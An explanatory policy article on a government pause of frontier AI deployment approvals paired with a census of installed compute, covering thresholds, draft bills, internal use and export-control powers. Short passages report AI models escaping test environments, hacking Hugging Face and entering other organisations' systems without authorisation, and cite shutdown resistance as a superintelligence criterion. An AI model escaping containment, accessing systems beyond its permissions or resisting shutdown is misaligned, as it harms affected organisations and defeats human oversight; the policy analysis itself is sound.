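# Pausing approvals of new high-capability AI deployments while counting installed compute

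## What would be paused and what would be counted

Under a deployment pause combined with a compute census, a government temporarily stops approving new deployments of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models while it reviews its rules. During the pause, it requires the owners of large computing installations to declare what they already have. Deployment means making a model available for use to the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff, though each law defines it differently. An approval is a government decision that a deployment needs to be lawful. The policy therefore assumes that the country already requires developers to get approval, or is prepared to introduce that requirement first.

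The pause would keep new high-capability models off the market while officials count the installed compute, and the census would spare their review from relying on outside estimates. Officials deciding how to treat the next generation of models would want to know how many firms have the hardware to train one, how many copies those firms could run afterwards, and who controls the sites. Each company can report on its own machines, but nobody can total the figures until someone with legal power asks for them. The two measures are useful together, but a government can count chips without pausing anything, as the United States set out to do in 2023, and someone who thinks the pause too expensive could reasonably want the census alone.

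The census counts installed compute, meaning AI chips that are in place and able to run. It excludes chips that are on order, in transit, in storage or retired. Such a count can show that a site has the capacity to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), but not what the site is computing. It also does not necessarily show who the computing is for, because the operator may rent capacity to tenants.

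### Training, inference and the units of compute

Training a model means feeding it very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both consist of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Multiplying two decimal numbers and adding a third takes two FLOP.

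Regulators use FLOP to measure the computation used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (available on GovInfo) set a reporting threshold for models at 10²⁶ operations. Hardware is measured by its speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the order's threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Running at full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 per cent of the maximum, the same training run would take 29 days.

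By a common rule of thumb, inference takes two FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters would then use 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on an answer of 1,000 tokens. A service that gave a billion such answers a day would take 500 days to use 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as the training run. Training and inference can run on largely the same chips, so a count of chips does not divide neatly into capacity for each.

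An AI chip is a processor that carries out many of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 100,000 of them reach the 10²⁰ threshold. The H100 is about twice as fast in lower-precision 8-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 are enough. Neither the 2023 order nor the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill with the same two thresholds, specifies a number format, so the number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold can vary by a factor of two.

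Because sites mix different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. If a newer chip does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 2.5 times the speed of an H100 at the same numerical precision, it counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. A hall with 10,000 H100s and 4,000 of the newer chips therefore holds 20,000 H100-equivalents.

The other way to size a site is by electrical power, in megawatts (millions of watts). One test in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, counts a site as an AI data centre if its load is above 20 megawatts and it has either liquid cooling or racks that can each draw 20 kilowatts. Twenty megawatts would power 1,000 such racks if all of it reached them. Suppose an H100 takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. Then 20 megawatts runs about 14,000 H100s, or 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s,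 which is a seventh of the 10²⁰ line. Reaching that line would take about 140 megawatts. A power threshold avoids the dispute over number formats, but newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the same 20 megawatts supports more compute each year.

### Three different halts

People who call for a pause on AI may mean any of three measures, and someone can support one and oppose the other two without contradiction.

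A deployment pause blocks new releases. Models already on the market stay available, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, keep running on users' own hardware. Training and construction also continue. What else continues depends on how deployment is defined. The 2024 U.S. Senate bill defines it as providing access "outside the custody of the developer", so the developer's own engineers could keep using a model that it couldn't release. The developer could also use the chips that would have served that model to customers to train its successor, and could therefore have a stronger model at the end of the pause than at the start.

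In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its newest models had escaped onto the open internet during an internal test and hacked into parts of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform, according to *AI Legislative Status*, a briefing from the lobbying team at the law firm Buchanan. A pause confined to outside release would not have prevented this. Whether to cover internal use is probably the most consequential choice in drafting a deployment pause.

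A training pause acts earlier, when new models are being made. The best-known request for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest, for at least six months. The institute, a think tank, explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. Fortune (2023) reported that developers could also keep refining existing systems. Inference would have continued at full scale, and companies would have kept building data centres. A laboratory that had finished training a stronger model before the pause could still have released it during the pause.

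A company can promise to pause training, deployment or both. In 2023 Anthropic undertook to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outran its safeguards, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Scaling means training larger models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill in that announcement, would stop both. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10²⁵ operations, or deploy one that was still unreleased, until a new federal department had its staff and its safety rules. That is much stricter than the 2023 letter, whose signatories were content for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, to continue. The 10²⁰ FLOP/s cluster would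 perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours at full speed.

A construction freeze restricts buildings and equipment. Under the U.S. Senate bill of 2026, nobody could build a new AI data centre or upgrade an existing one. Existing centres could keep running, and their tenants could train and release whatever they liked. The freeze would affect models later, as developers ran short of the capacity they had expected. This kind of halt has received the most votes so far. American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the November 2026 elections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Those votes are much stronger evidence of how people feel about data centres than of whether they would accept a delay to a new chatbot.

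The measures are easily confused. The opening findings of Sanders's construction bill, for example, quote the 2023 letter's demand for a halt to training as support for a halt to building. The letter contains no request to stop building. Its closest passage endorses OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers should at some point agree to limit the growth of the compute they use to create new models, and a developer could observe that limit while data centres continued to be built.

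During a deployment pause, installed compute keeps growing while the census is under way, whereas it would barely change during a construction freeze. A census taken during a deployment pause therefore needs a fixed reference date, and its totals will be out of date by the time the review ends.

### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

The Future of Life Institute's letter of 22 March 2023, which more than 31,000 people have signed, contained both halves of the policy but did not connect them. The institute called for a six-month pause and asked developers to work with policymakers on stronger governance, including the tracking of "large pools of computational capability". It wanted the pause to be verifiable, but Fortune pointed out that the letter did not explain how verification would work. A register of large clusters is an obvious part of verification, because a training run above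 a high threshold needs many chips. The institute came close to connecting the pause with tracking in its answers to critics, where it suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above a compute threshold and repeated the call for tracking in the next sentence. It also conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months to put in place, which is also a problem for anyone who hopes to finish a census of compute during a short pause.

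No government imposed the moratorium, but seven months later the United States moved to count large computing clusters. Executive Order 14110 (GovInfo text) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Secretary set a better definition, the requirement covered machines in a single data centre, linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold also had to report their training plans, who held the trained weights, and the results of safety tests. None of these reporting requirements made a model's release conditional on government approval.

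The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before it had produced a settled census. His letter to Congress confirming the revocation is in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

A 2024 model bill, which the blogger thezvi examined in *RTFB*, combined permits for AI systems with hardware monitoring and emergency powers, all under a new federal agency. Campaigners for a halt were meanwhile moving away from pauses of fixed length. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support.

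In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging slower capability development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump dismissed the calls two days after the essay appeared. The four executives endorsed slower development, which is nearer to a training pause than to a deployment pause, so it would be a mistake to count them as supporters of a deployment pause.

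As of early December 2026, the federal government has no general power to withhold a frontier model from the market. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a legal digest. None of the proposals in Congress that Crowell & Moring surveyed in mid-November had been enacted. The midterm elections gave the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Trump can still veto bills. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

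Congress has enacted no law that pairs a deployment pause with a compute census. Three bills come closest. S. 5616, which Mitt Romney and four Senate colleagues introduced in December 2024, would have let an official prohibit individual deployments after a review, but it contained no general pause. It would also have required the owners of data centres above 10²⁰ operations per second to report each site's location and owner. S. 4214, a Senate bill of March 2026, would combine a construction freeze with quarterly public reports on AI data centres. Those reports would have to cover energy, water and jobs, but not the number of chips. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would impose the broadest pause of the three, but Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention an inventory of computing installations.

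## Deciding which AI deployments the pause covers

Whether the pause applies to a launch depends on how it defines the models and the acts it covers. The acts need defining because a company can do several things with a finished model besides selling access to it. Bills in Congress contain wording for both definitions, but their drafters meant it for reporting duties and case-by-case reviews. Vague wording does less damage there than in a moratorium, where a developer who wrongly assumes a launch is exempt breaks the law.

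### Which models

Most of the bills start from training compute. The U.S. Senate bill of 2024, S. 5616, sets its threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations and adds two conditions. The model must be general-purpose or designed to produce outputs on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities, and it must be "accessible to users in the United States". Before release, only the developer's staff can access a model, so a lawyer could argue that the bill's pre-deployment review doesn't apply to unreleased models. To avoid this problem, a pause would need to refer to models that a developer intends to offer in the country.

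The *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but defines more clearly what counts toward it. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a base model and 3 × 10²⁵ on later training would cross the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, though neither stage would cross it alone.

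A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, and an official can check it roughly from the size of the cluster and the length of the run. The test covers the models trained with the most compute but misses those that perform as well with less, which become more common as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models.

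The drafters prepared mainly for the second kind of drift. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it but never lower it. Under S. 5616, the Commerce Secretary could only recommend changes to Congress. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, another bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, Biometric Update reported. None of these officials could act alone to extend the rules to a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

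Measuring what a model can do would deal with that case. Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary 30-day reviews, does this. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency designates the models that pass a threshold, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). The law firm contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria are public. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warned that the government could widen or narrow its review without public notice. The White House finished the framework in August and still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A secret threshold is workable in a voluntary scheme, but under a pause it would leave developers unable to know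 which launches were illegal.

Even a public capability test has gaps. Testers need a finished or nearly finished model, so the developer learns whether it crosses the threshold only after paying to train it. Testers also find only the dangers they test for, so a cyber benchmark would not detect dangerous biology capabilities. A capability threshold can stay useful longer than a compute threshold because it describes what a model can do rather than the compute needed to produce that ability. But the test questions become less useful as models learn to answer them, and the number of models above the threshold keeps growing.

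Listing abilities is no easier. According to Crowell & Moring, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to access secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. Anthropic has already reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anyone using these criteria for a pause would have to state how much of each ability counts.

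The FRONTIER Act looks at a company's revenue and research spending, in addition to the compute line, to decide which developers carry heavier duties. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill, a "large" developer has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months, and a "very large" one has had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, used a single figure of $500 million in revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proposal would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget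 exceeds $1 billion.

Whether a test joins its spending and revenue thresholds with "and" or "or" changes which firms it covers. A laboratory that had spent $6 billion over three years and earned $20 million would escape the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier but fall within Anthropic's test. Accountants can check spending and revenue, and the thresholds spare small firms the paperwork. But they are a poor guide to which releases to pause, because a firm below the line could publish a model that a richer rival had to withhold. They also go out of date quickly because the industry's spending is growing so fast, and inflation alone would erode them.

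### Whether compute is good enough

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, raised the standard objection to compute thresholds when the Commerce Department proposed compulsory reporting in 2024. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* called computing power "a poor measure of AI model risk", arguing that some models that took a great deal of compute may pose little threat, while some that took less may perform better and be more dangerous. The think tank wanted thresholds based on performance, which officials would revise as models changed. The objection has more force against a pause than it had against the reporting rule, because the developer of a harmless model covered by the rule would only have to file some forms, whereas under a pause it could lose months of sales.

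Past government controls on other technologies with both civilian and military uses suggest a partial answer. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export-control rules published simple thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy suggests a similar approach for AI, with a public compute or capability screen backed by classified testing. Compute would then only have to identify which models to test, not measure their risk.

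Testing models above the compute threshold answers half of the objection. The agency could exempt a large model that the tests showed to be harmless, provided it had the power to do so during the pause. But a small, dangerous model would fall below the threshold and never be tested. A workable pause therefore needs both a published compute threshold and a power to add specific models below it based on their measured capabilities. The agency should publish its criteria for using that power even if it keeps the test questions secret.

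### What counts as deploying

The definition in S. 5616 covers any action to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access" to a model outside the developer's custody, but not use by the developer's own staff. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use separately from deployment. Its U.S. House of Representatives text defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, except where the primary purpose of access is to develop or evaluate the model. Other provisions would require large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally and to report on the resulting catastrophic risks, normally every three months. An emergency order could suspend internal use as well as deployment. A pause that copied only the Act's definition of "deploy" would omit these provisions on internal use.

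The reasons for excluding companies' internal use of AI from the pause are mostly practical. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that outsiders learn about a released model from its users, researchers, the press and competitors. An internal model produces no such signals, and regulators can't reliably discover that it exists. Staff may also fine-tune it and connect it to other systems continuously, so there is no distinct launch to block. A ban on staff use could also prevent the testing that a safety review depends on.

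Kwon and Casper nevertheless regard internal use as more worrying in some respects. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them edit code or start training runs. Dario Amodei has said that AI generates about 90 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, and OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A model withheld from customers could therefore help build a more capable successor. Internal use can also last a long time. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. A six-month pause on outside release would add another six months to such a period.

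The incidents of summer 2026 are a better argument for rules on how developers contain models under test than for extending the pause to staff use. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments. These incidents show that serious trouble can come before release, but they happened during evaluation. Kwon and Casper count a system as internally deployed once it is working and generating value, and a pause that used their definition and exempted testing would not have prohibited those experiments. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

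Existing laws don't settle which deployments the pause should cover. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither defines the key term "extensively". Pistillo leaves open whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal use. The Act covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those made and used solely for scientific research and development.

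A pause should cover operational use of a new model by the developer's own staff. Otherwise, the developer could keep most of the model's benefit while the public waited. This would be difficult to enforce because officials would depend heavily on companies' own reports and on whistleblowers.

### Seven cases under the two bills

The table below applies each bill's wording to a hypothetical pause on every deployment of a model above 10²⁶ operations. Neither bill contains such a pause, so the results are interpretations of the bills' definitions. The FRONTIER Act column also uses that bill's concept of a "substantial modification", a change that currently triggers a public report.

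| Case | S. 5616 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| New flagship offered online | Paused | Paused |
| Point release of an approved model | Unclear | Paused if new or substantially modified |
| New agent product on an old model | Unclear | Paused if the developer adds a feature that calls for a new risk assessment |
| Security patch | Unclear if it changes the weights | Probably allowed |
| Release of weights | Paused | Paused |
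| Staff-only use | Allowed | Paused only if the pause names internal use |
| Access for selected defenders | Paused | Paused |

Lawyers could dispute whether the definition in S. 5616 covers even a flagship model that customers use online, because the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. If "outside the custody of the developer" describes the model rather than the access, the definition excludes online services. The words "otherwise provide access" make that reading unlikely, but a pause should expressly mention hosted access.

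Point releases, the minor updates between flagship models, are harder to classify. S. 5616 has no rule for deciding when an updated model becomes a different one. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature, that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Catastrophic risk here means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This definition works well for new features but poorly when a developer retrains a model to be much more capable and offers it in exactly the same way. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write detailed criteria, and a six-month pause would be over by then, so the pause itself would have to include the criteria.

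An agent product lets a model take actions over many steps, such as running code or operating a browser. If the developer adds this ability to an old model, the FRONTIER Act's reference to new features probably applies. If an independent start-up builds the agent using access to the model that it already rents, neither bill's release duties apply to the start-up, because both bills place those duties on the model's developer. Whether the pause covers an old model with new tools could therefore depend on who assembled the product.

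Whether the pause covers a patch depends on what the patch changes. Repairing a server or a filter that screens requests leaves the model unchanged, so the pause clearly doesn't cover it. Retraining the model to resist a new attack changes its weights, and S. 5616 has no exemption for that. Under the FRONTIER Act, the retraining would count only if it were a significant change that required a new assessment.

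Both bills cover the release of model weights. S. 5616 names open-source release, while the FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of substantial modification. Under a pause based on the FRONTIER Act, a model already approved for online use would therefore need a second approval before its weights were released. That is sensible, because the developer cannot recall copies once people have downloaded them.

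An example of the last case came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would give select partners its Mythos model to strengthen their cyber defences before its wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of concern about the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities by itself, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). The partners were outside the company, so both definitions apply. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for evaluation would not cover this release, because the partners' main purpose was to secure their own software, not to assess Mythos. The Act's provision for confidential deployments would let a developer delay the public report for security reasons if it sent the report to the Under Secretary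 no later than the deployment, but the release would still count as a deployment.

A pause in either form would therefore have blocked access intended to reduce harm, and defenders would have lost their head start on attackers who might later get similar abilities from an open-weight or foreign model. But an automatic exemption would be easy to abuse, because a company could call its first paying customers defenders. De Mooy notes that the government's informal review process in summer 2026 included a limited set of organisations with approved access, but the criteria for selecting them remained unpublished. It would be safer to give named organisations permission for a stated purpose, under public criteria.

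### Released models, pending applications and exemptions

Models already on the market should stay there. Withdrawing them would be a recall, closer to the nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models that De Mooy describes than to a pause. S. 5616 has no rule for existing models, and its definition of deployment, read literally, would count each new customer as a new deployment because the developer would be providing access again. The pause should explicitly allow developers to keep offering existing models unchanged, to new customers as well as old. The cut-off should be the day of the announcement, because a cut-off a month later would give developers time to rush out whatever they had ready.

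For pending applications, the pause must suspend the review deadline and forbid release of the models until decisions resume. Under S. 5616, the official has 90 days from accepting a developer's notice to complete a review, and the bill's ban applies only to models that the official has prohibited. If a pause merely stopped officials from deciding, the 90 days would run out and the developer could release the model. With the deadline suspended, an application accepted 60 days before the announcement would have 30 days left when decisions resumed. Officials could continue testing during the pause so that the developer lost less time afterwards, but a developer that retrained the model while waiting would have to submit the new version.

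Exemptions for safety fixes, defence and research could each remove many deployments from the pause, even though all three sound reasonable. Developers can bundle an improvement with a safety fix, so they should be allowed to release a fix immediately only if it adds no feature, does not raise the model's score on the agency's tests of dangerous capabilities, and is reported to the agency the same day.

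The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so emergency orders largely can't reach the government's own use of AI, including for defence. If a pause had a similar exemption, developers could supply their newest models to the military while the public waited, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out. The bill's confidential-deployment provision is a better approach because it allows secrecy from the public but requires notice to the regulator.

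Research is the hardest of the three to confine. Kwon and Casper worry most about a model being used to help design its successor, which is itself research, so an exemption for "research and development" would protect that use. The pause should exempt research *on* the model, such as looking for its faults, but not research that employees do *with* it. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "primary purpose" is also too loose, because a developer could offer a trial version to thousands of customers and describe its main purpose as evaluation.

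### A scope clause in plain words

Put together, these choices give a clause along the following lines:

> From the day of this announcement until the pause ends, the agency will approve no new deployment of a covered model, and deployment without approval is unlawful. A model is covered if its training, including all later training, took more than 10²⁶ operations, or if the agency has named it under published criteria because of what it can do. The agency may release a model from the pause if tests show that it poses no serious risk. Deployment means giving anyone outside the developer access to the model, online or by releasing its weights, or letting staff use it for any work other than testing it. A retrained version counts as a new deployment, as does a new feature that requires a new assessment of serious risks. Anyone lawfully offering or using a model on the day of the announcement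 may continue, as long as the model stays unchanged. Developers may still issue repairs that add no capability if they tell the agency the same day. The agency may let named organisations, including government bodies, use a covered model for a stated defensive purpose or to study its safety.

Under the fourth paragraph, developers whose staff were already using their next model on the day of the announcement could keep using it but not improve it. Stopping them would interrupt work that depends on the model, and officials would probably struggle to find out which models staff were using.

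Testing a new model will be difficult to separate from using it for work. Anthropic gave its staff early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 "for provisional internal use and evaluation", according to a company document that Pistillo quotes. An engineer who writes code with a new model all day is also finding out how well it writes code. Limiting the number of testers would help a little.

Smaller models trained on a covered model's answers are another doubtful case. They can gain some of its abilities while staying far below 10²⁶ operations. Unless an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act provides otherwise, it extends to later models trained "in substantial part" on the outputs of a restricted one, and a pause could use the same wording. Proving where the training text came from would be harder, because people publish so much AI-written text that a developer may pick some up without meaning to.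 The clause also wouldn't cover a start-up that builds a powerful agent on an old, unchanged model, unless the legislature is willing to regulate everyone who rents access to such a model.

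## Finding the legal power to withhold approval

A government can withhold approval only where developers need it to deploy. The United States does not require this approval, so a deployment pause there would need a new statute or a very broad reading of an existing one.

The Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. Some officials had publicly compared their oversight plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ruled that out and kept the 30-day reviews voluntary. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, points out that the order sets no deadline for the government's responses and gives developers little way to contest a designation.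 Companies can tolerate both gaps in a voluntary scheme, but their lawyers would challenge them first if a pause were compulsory.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all three. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and does not specify who will choose the auditors. Its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But a law that copied the accord would make audits compulsory without requiring companies to get official approval, so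 officials would have none to withhold.

The June order's disclaimer of licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The export-control letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement applied "until further notice", and violating it carried civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

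Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a named company, without the public consultation that normally comes before a regulation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, said no interagency review took place and none was required.

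In principle, the department could send the same letter to every frontier developer and leave the licence applications unanswered. This would in effect pause deployment, and it is probably the closest an administration could come to a pause without Congress. The department would have to argue that a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server has received an export.

The claim is weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export only if there is a "release" of the technology. A user of Fable never sees its weights or source code, and the Commerce Department wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release. Its regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes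 reconstruct the source code from it. That exclusion undercuts Commerce's most likely reply, that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers.

Three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also treat remote use of cloud software as falling outside export controls, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in January to give the department power to control remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

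Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model's answer explains how to build a cyber weapon, the answer itself might qualify as technology, and the user has clearly received it. This argument could justify controls on some answers, but a ban on all foreign access is harder to justify this way. Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

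Weights are different, because anyone who receives a copy has the technology itself. But the regulations exempt software that its owner has made widely available to the public, so a company that published its weights might escape a rule that applied to a competitor who kept them on its own servers, even though a pause would have more reason to stop the company that published. A developer could also avoid the rule by checking its customers' identities well enough to serve only Americans. The June letter stopped domestic use because Anthropic lacked such a system, and a company that expected another letter would have good reason to build one.

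No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce rescinded the controls on 30 June, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Future plaintiffs would also be at a disadvantage because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. They would have to argue that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers or had violated the Constitution.

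While the controls lasted, they worked much like a licensing system. On 26 June, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). White House officials had first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the guardrails on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. Around the same time, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted organisations at the White House's request. Dean Ball, who wrote much of Trump's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

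An administration can already stop a release for a few weeks by letter or request. Keeping every new model off the market for months this way would be much harder, because each developer would have more to gain from suing and a judge would have time to rule.

The government's power as a customer can't replace a legal power to withhold approval. In February and March, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record the government produced to justify these measures as "slim". The measures took customers away from Anthropic but did not forbid it to release anything, and Fable 5 went on sale a few months later.

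### Bills that could block a model

Members of Congress and Anthropic itself have proposed clearer powers. The table compares five proposals, none of which is law.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what finding | How fast | Appeal | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | The developer has not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks | Review within 90 days | Second review; Commerce Secretary | One model |
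| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Provisional order, then a final one | Expedited hearing; federal courts in Washington | One model |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Undecided | The model is unsafe | Undecided | Federal court | Certain models |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Depends on the judge | The government must win in court first | One model |
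| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, then a new department | None about any single model | At once | Constitutional challenge | Every new model above the threshold |

S. 5616 comes closest to an ordinary approval system. A developer would test its model with a government-designed evaluation, send in the results and notify the Under Secretary, who could then open a review. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* (2024) reported that the process would include a "presumption of approval". The U.S. Senate text of the bill doesn't contain that phrase but has much the same effect, because only a prohibition can stop a release. Read literally, the bill doesn't require the developer to wait during the review.

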